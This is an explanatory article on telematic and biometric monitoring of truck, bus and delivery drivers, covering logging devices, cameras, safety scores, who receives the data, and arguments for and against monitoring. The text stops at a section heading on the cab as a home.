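# Telematic and biometric monitoring of drivers: safety, autonomy, gaming and discrimination

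## What is recorded about drivers and who receives it

Telematic and biometric monitoring records how people who drive for a living handle their vehicles, how long they work, and how alert and healthy they are. Telematics are the sensors and radio links, in a vehicle or a phone, that record and send location, speed, braking and similar data. Biometric measurements concern the driver's body, including the eyelids, head position, heart rate, brain activity and the findings of a medical examination. Truck, bus, delivery and ride-hailing drivers are among the most closely monitored workers. Their employers use the data to coach, pay and discipline them, regulators use it to enforce limits on working hours, and insurers use it to set prices and settle claims.

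The main argument for monitoring drivers is that it may prevent crashes, which kill more American workers than any other cause. In 2019, 1,270 people died on the road at work, according to *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a guide from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Opponents object that the equipment takes away drivers' privacy and their freedom to use their own judgement, and that employers can use it for purposes that have little to do with safety. Others would allow it under strict limits on who may see what, and for how long. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether monitored drivers crash less, and the answers depend on what the devices measure.

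### The devices

American law has required an electronic logging device (ELD) in most long-haul trucks since December 2017. The device connects to the engine and records driving time in order to enforce the hours-of-service rules, which limit how long a commercial driver may drive and work before resting. J. J. Keller (2024), a compliance publisher, reproduces the federal list of what the device must record: date, time, location, engine hours, miles, and the identity of the driver, the vehicle and the carrier (the company that moves the freight or passengers). The device records all of this at log-on and log-off, when the engine starts or stops, at every change of duty status, and once an hour while the vehicle is in operation. In normal driving, the location must be accurate to within one mile, according to J. J. Keller.

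The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, explains in its *FAQ* that an electronic logging device (ELD) need not collect speed, braking or steering data. The rule does not require real-time tracking either, but carriers may track their trucks in real time for business reasons. The log combines automatic measurements with the driver's own entries. Once the truck reaches a set speed of no more than 5 mph, the ELD switches the driver's status to "driving", and nobody may later shorten the driving time it recorded in motion. Loading, waiting and other non-driving work appear in the log only if the driver enters them.

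Commercial telematics collect more data, using an accelerometer to measure how sharply the vehicle slows, speeds up or swerves, a satellite receiver for position and speed, and a link to the engine for fuel use and idling. The system records an event when a reading crosses a pre-set threshold. According to NIOSH, companies usually receive the data almost in real time and use it to plan trips, save fuel and coach drivers. A ride-hailing or delivery platform can collect much of this data without fitting anything to the car, because the driver's phone already contains an accelerometer and a satellite receiver.

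Cameras face the road, the driver or both. Some record continuously, while others keep a clip only when something triggers them. Camden, Glenn and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems*, call it a misconception among drivers that the cameras record all the time, because the system saves and uploads video only after a trigger such as hard braking. That is true of event-triggered cameras but not of continuous ones, and drivers cannot easily tell by looking which kind they have.

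Camden and colleagues also describe a change in how these systems detect events. In older systems, an accelerometer flags a possible event and a person watches the clip to decide whether it was one. Newer systems run image-recognition software on the video itself, so a phone in the hand or a glance away from the road can set off an alert in the cab within moments, without any jolt to the vehicle.

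Fatigue detectors infer drowsiness from signs on the face and in the steering. The vendors whom the trade newspaper interviewed for Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras* listed eye closure, blinking, yawning, a drooping head, drifting between lanes and uneven speed. Abhishek Gupta of Motive, a maker of fleet cameras, separated drowsiness, which a single closing of the eyes may reveal, from fatigue, which builds over hours and needs several signs taken together. The position of the camera matters as well. From high on the windscreen, a driver looking down at a phone can resemble one whose eyes have shut, and David Julian of Netradyne, another vendor, said a sensor lower and closer to the face tells the two apart better. (How often detectors err, and on whose faces, is a separate question.)

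Wearable devices are also used to detect the same state, including wristbands that track heart rate or movement and headbands or caps whose electrodes pick up brain activity. American truck and bus drivers who cross state lines must also pass a physical examination at least every two years, which covers eyesight, hearing and blood pressure, among other things. An examiner who suspects sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, can send the driver for a sleep study. The employer ordinarily learns whether the driver holds a valid certificate, but not the full findings. Drivers must also take drug and alcohol tests, some of them at random.

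### How common the equipment is

Good figures are scarce. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *VIUS Summary Statistics Report* (2025) gives the most official ones, from a survey of vehicle owners covering 2021. Driver-facing cameras were on 15.3% of vehicles, and on 34.65% of those from model years 2021 and 2022. Satellite fleet tracking was on 6.71% of vehicles and telematics on 0.88%.

These percentages are weak evidence about working drivers. The survey covers 179 million vehicles, most of them pickups and sport utility vehicles in private use, and trucks above 26,000 pounds make up only 2.48% of the total. Some answers also look unreliable. Owners reported telematics on 1.54% of the newest vehicles but internet access on 41.44%, which suggests that many did not recognise the word "telematics".

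In a 2021 survey of fleets by the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, 34% used cameras facing only the road and 25% used cameras facing both the road and the driver. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, said in June 2026 that fleets were "increasingly adopting" in-cab monitoring, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* (2026), but ATRI gave no figure. It is fairly clear that monitoring is growing, but the current share of commercial drivers with a camera facing them is unclear.

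### From a hard brake to a severity grade

In the field study *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) used one vendor's commercial equipment to monitor 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. The vehicles were refrigerated box trucks that restocked convenience stores and pickups that served oil and gas sites.

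For a medium-duty truck, the accelerometer threshold for hard braking was 0.236 g, or a loss of about 5 mph every second. At that rate a truck would stop from 30 mph in roughly six seconds, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The researchers had asked for a more sensitive trigger than the vendor's usual commercial setting because they wanted one that stayed fixed throughout.

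Crossing the threshold made the unit save 30 seconds of video and sound, 15 from before the trigger and 15 from after, with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. In some phases of the study, a light by the mirror also flashed yellow or red. The unit sent the clip wirelessly to the vendor, and one of the vendor's trained observers checked it against a list of about 60 behaviours, including leaving a seat belt unfastened, texting, eating, smoking, yawning, making a rude gesture and tampering with the equipment. A driver who braked because of someone else's mistake could therefore be recorded doing something unrelated. This happened often, and unfastened belts alone made up about 41% of the 34,899 behaviours the observers coded.

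Each behaviour carried points, and the total determined the clip's severity grade, from 0 (nothing risky) to 4. Texting alone could earn a 3 or 4, while driving without a seat belt could do so only in combination with other behaviour, such as moderate speeding. The vendor flagged clips graded 3 or 4 on a website where supervisors could watch them. During the coaching phase, supervisors aimed to meet every driver with such a clip in the same week and go over the recorded events in order to change how he or she drove. Of 292 drivers who triggered a clip graded 3 or 4 in that phase, 258 had at least one logged coaching session.

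Of 73,099 sampled clips recorded by the trigger, 16% had an obstructed view and another 2% had missing data. Of the remaining 59,718, 55% showed no risky driving. An accelerometer reading is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the vendor's normal, less sensitive trigger would presumably record fewer clips without risky driving. NIOSH notes in its guide that a single harsh brake may have been the driver's safest choice, while a run of them may point to tiredness or distraction.

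Drivers also learned to "drive softer" and set off the camera less often, perhaps while still using the phone. To keep clips coming in, the vendor adjusted its commercial triggers from time to time for all vehicles of a given type at once.

### From events to a score

Fleet software combines these events into a safety score, a single number per driver that employers use for coaching and sometimes for pay or discipline. Samsara, a large vendor, publishes its method, which starts each driver at 100. For most behaviours, the software multiplies the number of events by a weight, divides by thousands of miles driven, and subtracts the result. It measures speeding as a share of driving time, and tailgating and inattention per hour of driving. If a reviewer labels the clip of the box truck "defensive driving", the software ignores the hard brake and counts only the good behaviour, so the same three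 seconds can lower or raise the score depending on the label.

An invented example shows how much depends on the settings. Two drivers work for one company for four weeks. Driver A hauls freight between cities, 10,000 miles in 200 hours, with 8 hard brakes and 2 phone events. Driver B delivers in town, 2,000 miles in 100 hours, with 3 hard brakes and no phone use. The starting weights, 4 for a hard brake and 10 for a phone, are the defaults in Motive's *Safety Score*, though Motive's own calculation converts them into points differently. The rule is:

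Score = 100 − (hard brakes × 4 + phone events × 10) ÷ (miles ÷ 1,000)

For A, that is 100 − (32 + 20) ÷ 10 = 94.8. For B, it is 100 − 12 ÷ 2 = 94.0.

| Rule | Driver A | Driver B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for distance | 48.0 | 88.0 | B |
| Per 1,000 miles, weights 4 and 10 | 94.8 | 94.0 | A |
| Per 1,000 miles, weights 2 and 10 | 96.4 | 97.0 | B |
| Per 100 driving hours, weights 4 and 10 | 74.0 | 88.0 | B |

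Each driver's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting by the mile favours A, who has little to brake for on the motorway, while counting by the hour favours B. Chance also affects B's score more because B drives fewer miles. One extra hard brake would lower B's score by two points and A's by less than half a point. Motive gives no score until a driver has covered 100 miles, and at that distance a single hard brake would take 40 points off under this invented rule.

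Employers control many of these settings. Motive lets a fleet change the weights and thresholds, and warns that looser thresholds inflate scores. If a company stops recording hard cornering, every driver gets full marks for cornering. Two drivers with a score of 90 at different companies may therefore drive very differently.

The evidence for the weights given to each behaviour is uneven. Samsara bases its defaults on how severe and how frequent each behaviour typically is in data from its customers' mixed fleets. Motive says its weights are designed to indicate the risk of a collision. But Nick Saeger of Sentry Insurance, which receives Motive data from its trucking customers, told Transport Topics that Sentry was getting closer to a reliable link between particular behaviours and accidents but was "not quite there yet". Tesla states that its *Safety Score*, for private drivers, predicts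 the number of collisions per million miles. Each one-unit rise in its hard-braking measure multiplies the prediction by about 1.26, compared with only 1.01 for unbuckled driving. Seat belts do little to prevent collisions but greatly improve the chance of surviving one, so a score that aims to prevent deaths ought to give unbuckled driving more weight than one that predicts crashes.

### Who receives the data

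Drivers often see less of the data about them than anyone else who receives it. Samsara offers drivers a safety dashboard with the past 30 days of their own record. Motive's software lets a fleet hide a driver's score from the driver by ticking one box. Drivers see more with electronic logs, where a carrier's proposed corrections go to the driver for approval and the original entries stay on file.

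Supervisors get the clips, grades and rankings. The parent company of Mole-Master, an Ohio industrial cleaning company, told Transport Topics that managers found more than 200 tailgating alerts from one driver and saw one more incident after talking to the driver. The parent company also uses the data in performance reviews. Samsara advises customers never to base hiring, firing, pay or hours on the score alone, but this advice is not binding. Motive leaves bonus thresholds to the fleet. The records can also include driving outside working hours. At the oil and gas company that Bell and colleagues studied, employees could use their trucks privately, and the researchers could not tell which events happened during work.

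Vendors hold all the footage. Gupta told Transport Topics that a team of more than 400 people at Motive watches and labels every video its cameras capture, and that the company trains its detection software on the labeled videos. Camden and colleagues collected objections from drivers, including that unknown people can watch the footage while drivers have no say in it.

Insurers receive data mostly when the customer agrees to share it. Usage-based insurance goes furthest, because its price depends on recorded driving. Sentry offers only "a nominal discount" to trucking companies that share their Motive data, and its safety consultants use the data to plan coaching. After a crash, early notice from the vehicle also lets an insurer send an adjuster sooner.

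Regulators can inspect the logs at the roadside, where an officer can call up the current day and the previous seven. Carriers must keep the records for six months. The rules forbid a carrier to use log data to harass a driver, but the FMCSA defines harassment as pushing the driver to break the hours rules or to drive while ill or exhausted, and it imposes a penalty only where it finds an underlying hours violation. A dispatcher who uses the same data to hurry a driver within legal hours does not break that rule. Regulators also score carriers, and they too must choose what to divide violations by. According to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), the FMCSA divided hours violations by the number of relevant inspections, and used a factor of up to 1.6 to allow for trucks that cover long distances.

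Police and courts also receive footage, and it can help either side. Mole-Master's video helped police establish that a car that had hit one of its trucks was stolen, and carriers can send clips to an FMCSA program that marks certain crashes as not preventable. But opposing lawyers can request the same stored footage. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024), an ATRI study based on a survey of 2,100 drivers, legal experts and insurers, found that drivers and legal experts both preferred event-triggered cameras, since continuous footage can give plaintiffs evidence. Leslie advises carriers to follow a written policy of deleting reviewed clips that show no incident, and to stop counting false triggers as events. The vendor in Bell and colleagues' study declined to grade collisions for liability reasons, presumably because a grade would look like a written opinion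 on fault.

### Who is monitored and who is insured

In the simplest case, the driver is employed by a carrier that owns the truck, chooses the equipment, buys the liability insurance and collects any discount on it. The driver supplies the data and may lose a bonus or a job because of it.

An owner-operator, who owns the truck and works independently or under contract to a carrier, may be both the driver being recorded and the recipient of the records. FMCSA rules allow owner-operators to have two accounts on one logging device, a driver account and an office account for managing the driver's records. Owner-operators with their own operating authority buy their own insurance and keep any savings from monitoring. Those under contract to a larger carrier usually drive under its liability policy, and often with its cameras, but pay for repairs to their own trucks.

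Ride-hailing and delivery platforms generally treat drivers as independent contractors, but they collect drivers' data through the app and can cut off their access to work. In the United States, the platform's insurance typically covers liability during a trip and the driver's personal policy covers private use, so two insurers may have an interest in the same driver's braking data. Most of Amazon's van drivers work for small contracting firms, but Amazon decides on the cameras in their vans.

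These splits matter because monitoring can change behaviour, or appear to, in several ways. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost. A driver whose employer pays for dented bumpers has less reason to reverse slowly than one who pays for the dents. Recording how the driver reverses is one way to make up for that weaker incentive.

Selection occurs when safer or riskier drivers are more likely to choose monitoring. If mostly careful drivers sign up for an insurer's tracking app, its users will crash less than other drivers even if the app changes nobody's driving.

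Displacement is a shift of risk from behaviour the equipment measures to behaviour it doesn't. For example, a driver who loses points for every hard brake may go through an amber light they would once have stopped for.

Gaming means improving a measurement without improving what it is meant to measure. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study of ambulance crews in which belt sensors recorded near-perfect use, although some drivers may have fastened the belt behind their backs.

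## The case for monitoring drivers

Supporters of monitoring disagree about how much of it should be compulsory. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the industry's main trade body, defends compulsory electronic logs but wants carriers to decide for themselves about cameras. In *Statement of Chris Spear* (2026), the ATA's president told a Senate subcommittee that functioning logs prevent fatigue crashes and "support fair competition", presumably because a carrier that keeps to the hours rules can otherwise lose freight to one that breaks them. A year earlier, in another *Statement of Chris Spear* (2025), he called it an "egregious overstep" for the Department of Transportation to add conditions, including driver-facing cameras, to an apprenticeship scheme for drivers under 21.

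The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, wants video recorders to be mandatory on all buses and trucks over 10,000 pounds. Its request, dated March 2022, is on the list of open recommendations kept by NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Some of the largest carriers have also gone further than the ATA. According to The Truckers Report, the Trucking Alliance, whose members include Swift, Knight and J.B. Hunt, announced that members must adopt a set of safety systems that includes driver-facing cameras.

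Most of these groups argue that crashes kill many people, that drivers and employers miss the warning signs, that better information would change how people drive, and that the lives saved justify the intrusion. Each step depends on factual claims that could prove false.

### Deaths at work and on the road

Road crashes killed 1,146 of the 5,070 American workers who died of injuries at work in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Falls, slips and trips killed 844. The dead included 798 drivers of heavy trucks, though not all of them died in crashes. Workers in transport and moving jobs died at a rate of 12.5 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.3 for all workers. In Australia, truck drivers alone accounted for 23% of work-related injury deaths over ten years, according to Safe Work Australia's *Truck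 drivers WHS profile* (2025). The agency also reports that vehicle incidents caused 79 of the country's 188 work deaths in 2024.

Most people who die in truck crashes are outside the truck. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) counts 5,340 deaths in 2024 in crashes involving trucks over 10,000 pounds, including some trucks in private use. Of the dead, 920 were in the truck, 3,753 were in other vehicles, and 667 were pedestrians, cyclists or others on the road, so 83% were outside the truck. A truck driver who texts mostly risks other people's lives, which is probably the best reason to treat driving differently from other dangerous work such as roofing, where a worker who skips the harness mostly risks his own.

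But monitoring truck drivers could prevent only some of these deaths. In fatal crashes between a large truck and one other vehicle, the other vehicle's front struck the truck's rear in 21.2% of cases, and the truck's front struck the other vehicle's rear in 6.6%. These figures don't establish fault, since a truck can stop suddenly or stand unlit on the road. Truck drivers in fatal crashes were also less likely than car drivers to be over the usual legal alcohol limit (4% compared with 25%). If investigators found that truck drivers' conduct rarely contributed to fatal crashes, the death toll would be a weak argument for monitoring them.

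Spear argues that official figures understate distracted driving because drivers are reluctant to admit it and police struggle to detect it. NHTSA reported distraction in 8% of fatal crashes in 2022, a figure that covers all motorists. If Spear is right, cameras are needed partly to measure how much distraction there is.

### What drivers and employers miss

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that federal rules allow truck drivers up to 11 hours at the wheel, and that surveys indicate many work longer than permitted. The institute calls fatigue a known crash risk. Supporters of monitoring add that drivers judge their own sleepiness badly because being tired dulls their judgement. Drivers paid by the mile also lose money by stopping. A log or an eyelid sensor does not depend on how alert the driver feels.

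This would be wrong if drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness predicted lapses as well as the devices did. It would also matter less if drivers usually knew they were tired and carried on anyway. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019), in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, found some sign of this in interviews for Australia's heavy-vehicle regulator. Participants wanted the law to give drivers an uncontestable "authority to stop" when they thought continuing was unsafe. Drivers who need such a right presumably know, at least sometimes, that they should stop, and an alarm would help them only if the company accepted a late delivery.

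In the same interviews, close to 80 drivers, owners, schedulers and safety staff from 12 freight and bus companies, along with eight equipment suppliers, agreed almost unanimously that effective use of fatigue detectors would greatly reduce fatigue and distraction. But the regulator had chosen companies that already used the equipment, and the suppliers sold it. The companies also wanted more flexible working hours in return for using the detectors well, so they had a commercial reason to praise them. An earlier phase of the project had concluded that the devices still lacked substantial evidence from real operations.

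Employers are not in the cab, so they often don't know how their drivers behave. Ryder, a large logistics company, had assumed that its drivers wore seat belts and did not text until video showed many of them doing otherwise, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *NTSB Explains How Video Recorders Could Have a Major Impact on Safety* (2018). An analyst at Mole-Master's parent company told Transport Topics of the driver with more than 200 tailgating alerts: "We would never have known that".

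Crash investigators argue for monitoring with two cases, described in Heavy Duty Trucking. In California, a FedEx truck crossed a median and hit a chartered bus head-on. Fire destroyed the truck's engine computer and there was no video, so the NTSB could only speculate about why the driver drifted. In the other case, a bus hit a barrier between a motorway and an exit. The driver had slept five hours and then commuted five hours to work, so without video, investigators might well have blamed fatigue. The video pointed to other causes: it was dark and raining, the driver was unsure of the lanes, and earlier damage had left the barrier without proper reflectors. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had little to do with the crash and that the road needed fixing.

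Cameras would add little if employers could already identify their risky drivers from complaints, traffic violations and damaged vehicles. Greyhound had such information about a driver whose crash the NTSB investigated. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that his paper file contained 13 written reprimands, nine of them for speeding, although his official record had only three entries. Cameras on the bus had also recorded 71 risky events in the year before the crash. Greyhound apparently made little use of either the reprimands or the recordings. It had rules against tampering with the cameras but, according to the NTSB, no policy for using them to improve driving.

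### How information might change behaviour

Supporters expect recording to make driving safer by showing drivers habits they did not know they had, or by making them take more care because someone will notice carelessness. James Moore, a driver for the carrier Saia, described the first effect at an NTSB seminar that Heavy Duty Trucking covered in 2018. He had not wanted a camera, but accepted it after seeing that footage could improve even a safety-minded driver.

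Economists describe the carrier as a "principal" who pays an "agent", the driver, but cannot observe how much care the driver takes. Suppose careful driving costs the driver $10 a trip in time and effort, and lowers the chance of a $200,000 crash from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Care then saves an average of $20 a trip, which is more than it costs. But if the driver bears only a tenth of the loss from a crash, care saves the driver only $2 a trip and still costs $10, so a driver who thinks only about money will not take it.

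If the carrier fined drivers who crash, the fine would have to be $80,000 to supply the missing $8 of incentive, because careful driving lowers the risk of a crash by only 1 in 10,000. Few drivers could pay that. Careful drivers would still crash two-thirds as often as careless ones, and they would owe the same fine.

Monitoring allows a much smaller penalty. Suppose a device flags half of all careless trips and one in 20 careful trips. Driving carefully lowers the chance of a flag by 45 percentage points, so a deduction of about $18 per flag is enough (0.45 × $18 = $8.10). False flags would cost a careful driver about 90 cents a trip on average.

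The result depends heavily on the device's accuracy. If it flagged 40% of careful trips instead, the deduction would have to rise to $80 and the careful driver would lose $32 a trip on average, so the carrier would have to raise basic pay considerably to keep that driver. The economists' argument fails if the recorded events do not distinguish careful from careless driving. It is also weaker if drivers already take enough care because they fear for their lives and licences, or if they become careful only about what the device measures. Economists have tested the reasoning with minibus owners and drivers in Kenya.

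A controlled trial would be evidence against coaching if coached drivers went on driving as before, or if recorded events fell but crashes did not.

### A price for how people drive

Insurers make a related argument about fairness. Conventional motor insurance prices people largely by group, using age, postcode and, in much of the United States, credit history. A careful 20-year-old therefore pays for the crashes of careless 20-year-olds and can do little to change that. A price based on recorded driving would reflect the person's own behaviour. Drivers could pay less by slowing down or putting the phone away, which would reduce moral hazard.

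The argument also applies to new truck drivers. In 2025, Spear said carriers had reported difficulty insuring apprentices aged 18 to 20. An insurer that knows only a driver's age has some reason to turn away an 18-year-old, but several months of speed and braking data might justify offering coverage.

Pricing insurance by recorded driving is fairer only if the data measure how someone drives rather than where and when they have to work. People who work night shifts cannot avoid driving in the dark, and drivers in crowded cities brake more. A price that rose with night driving and braking could end up charging people for their postcode again. The case for these prices would fail if recorded driving predicted claims no better than the older factors, or if it predicted them mainly because it was correlated with those factors.

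### Lawsuits and premiums

Carriers also buy cameras to defend themselves in court. After a serious crash, injured people usually sue the carrier as well as the driver, because the carrier has more money and insurance. The industry calls a very large jury award, usually one above $10 million, a "nuclear verdict". Insurers price such awards into their premiums, so carriers that have never lost a case can end up paying for them too. Carrier Atlas' *Driver Life on the Road*, a page on a trucking website, links these verdicts to the spread of cameras that face both the road and the driver, but gives no figures.

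Video can end a dispute early. Michael Lasko, an executive at Boyle Transportation and its sister company Skelton USA, told Transport Topics that drivers now expect a carrier to protect them from false claims. Most of the two companies' accidents happen along the side of the truck, often because an inattentive car driver drifts into it. The trucks have cameras facing the road and along each side, so a carrier can clear its drivers in many such cases without filming them.

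The legal argument for also filming the driver is that a view of the road cannot show whether the driver was paying attention, as Heavy Duty Trucking points out. A plaintiff's lawyer can accept that the car swerved and still argue that an alert trucker would have braked sooner. Footage of the driver's eyes on the road can be used to rebut this, but footage of a phone in the driver's hand could lose the carrier the case. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* lists the fear that cameras will "magnify truck driver negligence" among the reasons carriers gave for not using them. Stored warnings that nobody acted on, like the 71 events at Greyhound, could also help a plaintiff.

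In a 2026 statement, the ATA's Spear supported a House provision that would block lawsuits for failing to equip vehicles beyond federal safety standards. The provision would presumably remove one legal reason to buy a camera.

Carriers can also install cameras to reduce liability costs, which footage can do even if it doesn't prevent any crashes. A carrier that spends $50,000 a year on cameras recovers that money if it uses the footage to defeat one false claim for $50,000. This argument would fail if carriers with video paid as much as others to settle similar claims. Lower premiums are a less certain benefit. Sentry's discount for shared data is small, and Nick Saeger, its pricing executive, told Transport Topics that having cameras "doesn't necessarily mean they're going to be better fleets."

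### The public's gain and the driver's loss

A crash in Ohio in November 2023 is among the NTSB's clearest examples of what monitoring might prevent. A truck on Interstate 70 failed to slow for a line of traffic and hit the back of it. Three students on a coach and three people in a car died, and more than 40 others were injured, according to Truckers News' *NTSB*. Overdrive's *'Inattentive' truck driver blamed for fatal 2023 truck-bus crash* reports that the driver took no evasive action, although brake lights were visible ahead, and that investigators never learned why he was inattentive. The NTSB listed the lack of an in-cab monitoring system as a contributing factor. It recommended that such systems be required on new trucks over 10,000 pounds, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB to Feds*.

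The NTSB reasoned that a monitoring system could have returned the driver's attention to the road. An alarm in the cab can do that without sending anything to an employer, so the Ohio crash is better evidence for alarms than for stored footage. The NTSB has argued separately for footage, and told one carrier, Triton Logistics, to use video from inside and outside the cab to improve training, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements*.

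The AAA Foundation's *Video-Based Onboard Safety Monitoring Systems* estimates that the economic benefit of video monitoring to the public far exceeds its cost. The foundation based its estimate of how many crashes the systems could prevent on the best available studies and advice from a panel of government and industry experts. The estimate depends on the quality of those studies, and it is hard to put a dollar value on a driver's loss of privacy. In June 2026, ATRI (2026) was still asking carriers for safety figures from before and after they installed cameras.

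Defenders of monitoring also say it is less intrusive than drivers fear. *It's about safety, not a peep show* (Klepper, 2026), a lawyer's column for truckers, makes this point about event-triggered cameras, though some fleets record continuously. The public-benefit argument would fail if monitoring prevented few crashes, or if something less intrusive, such as automatic emergency braking or an alarm that stores no data, prevented as many. Even if these effects were known, people could reasonably disagree about how much privacy a given reduction in deaths is worth.

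Some drivers have come to accept cameras. Ryder's safety manager, Randy Tomlinson, said in 2018 that the company's drivers were sceptical until footage cleared several of them in accident claims, after which they were much more amenable. But most of the drivers Higginson and colleagues interviewed preferred devices that send alerts about dangerous events over continuous surveillance.

These accounts are not typical. Tomlinson was describing other people's opinions, and Moore belonged to a team of drivers who represent the ATA. In ATRI's 2023 research, drivers who already had driver-facing cameras rated them 2.24 out of 10 on average, according to CDLLife. ATRI's *Highlighted Research* reports that approval was 87% higher where carriers used the footage for specific preventive safety measures. If that increase applied to the average driver, the score would still be about 4.2.

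## The case against monitoring drivers

Drivers who dislike cameras often dislike the feeling of being watched. Their associations, and the scholars who agree with them, also argue that monitoring addresses the wrong problem. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Data Driven* (2022), which describes how digital monitoring has changed long-haul trucking. Her fieldwork took almost three years and covered 11 states and hundreds of truckers, according to FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*. Levy objects that electronic logging devices are used to police tired drivers but do not address what made them tired. She does not want to repeal the mandate that requires the devices, and told FreightWaves that "getting rid of them isn't going to solve the problems either".

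The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) tried to stop the mandate in court. In 2011 it persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down an earlier, narrower rule because the regulator had not ensured that carriers could not use the recorders to harass drivers. Congress then ordered the devices for most interstate trucks. OOIDA sued again and lost in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017). The association did win some concessions, including a formal procedure for harassment complaints. More recently it opposed electronic IDs for trucks as the work of "Big Brother", according to *'Data Driven' explores use of Big Brother in trucking* in its magazine, Land Line.

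Unions play a smaller part in this dispute because few long-haul drivers belong to one. Levy says in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022) that about 60% of the industry was unionised in the early 1970s and 25% in the 1990s. Where unions remain, they seem to affect how drivers are monitored. A camera vendor's representative told Overdrive, a magazine for owner-operators, that unionised fleets were not adopting cameras that also film the driver. In Canada, a United Steelworkers local challenged a forestry company whose cameras continuously recorded video, sound and location in the vehicles that took workers to and from the forest. HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy* reports that in 2024 the arbitrator found numerous privacy and procedural breaches.

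### Pay by the mile and unpaid waiting

Most long-haul drivers earn money only while the truck is moving. Federal rules let them drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and time spent waiting at a loading dock counts toward the 14 hours. Few carriers pay for the wait, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024).

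Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and averages 55 mph. With three hours of other work, the driver can drive for 11 hours, cover 605 miles and earn $363. If a slow warehouse adds two hours of waiting, the driver can drive for only nine hours and earns $297. The warehouse's delay costs the driver $66, which the driver could earn back legally only by averaging 67 mph. With a paper log, the driver could drive two extra hours and not record them. An electronic log makes that much harder, but it doesn't change the wait or the pay.

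Hurrying may be as dangerous as tiredness. In a 2006 federal study of 967 truck crashes, which the National Academies summarise, investigators linked fatigue to 13% of the trucks and driving too fast for the conditions to 22.9%. Levy argues that drivers sped up after the mandate and that crashes did not fall.

The logs are also an unreliable record of time spent waiting. Waiting counts towards the weekly limit on working hours only if the driver logs it as work, so a driver who wants to drive more miles later in the week has a reason to log it as rest. Levy told Land Line that the government is "regulating down", meaning that it regulates drivers rather than the companies that set their pay and schedules. By her figures, a driver's annual pay fell from $110,000 in 1980 to $47,000 in 2022, presumably adjusted for inflation. Federal law also does not require employers to pay truckers overtime.

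It is harder to show that better pay would prevent crashes. The best-known evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, a large carrier that raised pay by an average of 39% in the 1990s. Belzer and colleagues (2002) found that higher pay was associated with about 50% fewer crashes over 13 months. But the company had also started hiring more experienced drivers and said it would keep only its safest existing ones, so the change in who was driving could explain much of the fall. Belzer and Sedo (2018) estimated that the best-paid drivers worked about 60 hours a week, while those paid roughly 18% less per mile worked about 70. They relied on drivers' own reports, and their model explained only a small share of the differences in hours.

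After reviewing these studies, the National Academies concluded that the evidence could not settle whether the method of pay affects safety. Almost every carrier in this part of the industry pays by the mile or the load, which leaves little to compare, and nobody has run a randomised trial. Land Line's opinion column *Truck driver pay study falls flat* (2024) called the result a dud. *Compensation and crash incidence*, which uses a national survey of driver wages, concludes more firmly that pay predicts crashes. Not all drivers want hourly pay. Two founding members of a drivers' group told the National Academies committee that the amount of pay matters, not the method, according to Overdrive's *'It's unconscionable' overtime pay not required*. If they are right, a switch to hourly wages that left earnings unchanged would do little for safety.

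The evidence on waiting is also mixed. The American Trucking Associations says numerous studies have failed to find even a rigorous correlation between waiting and crash risk, according to FreightWaves' *Truckers push FMCSA to make brokers pay for detention time*, but OOIDA disagrees. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that ATRI research found drivers go faster both before and after a long wait. Lost time may explain the higher speed afterwards but not beforehand, unless drivers hurry to docks where they expect a queue. A study by Blanco and colleagues (2011), which used cameras and sensors in working trucks, gives the argument better support. When drivers combined several hours of other work with driving, up to the 14-hour limit, their risk of a crash, near-crash or similar event rose with the total time worked.

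Even if pay is the main cause of fatigue, monitoring could still be worthwhile. A driver who is falling asleep is dangerous whatever the cause, and the people in other vehicles, who suffer most of the deaths in truck crashes, did not agree to take that risk. (Other motorists are often at fault, though. In the 2006 study, investigators attributed the main failure to the passenger vehicle's driver in 56% of crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle.) Some fatigue also has nothing to do with pay. Sleep apnoea is common among truckers, and in a 2011 survey cited by the National Academies, about half of drivers said that their nodding off at the wheel was unrelated to work.

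A government could also reform pay and keep the logs. Levy accepts this, writing that with meaningful economic reforms the devices "might well be one component of a healthy, reorganized trucking industry" (quoted in Levinson 2023, *'Data Driven' Review*). Paying drivers for waiting would require a trustworthy record of how long they waited. But drivers have reason to doubt that pay reform will come. According to *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a trucker's review essay in American Affairs, the government and large fleets promised that log data would help to reduce waiting and find parking, and both problems remain. The National Academies conclude that a carrier would struggle to compete if it were the only one to change its pay system, so reform would probably take legislation.

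### The cab as a home

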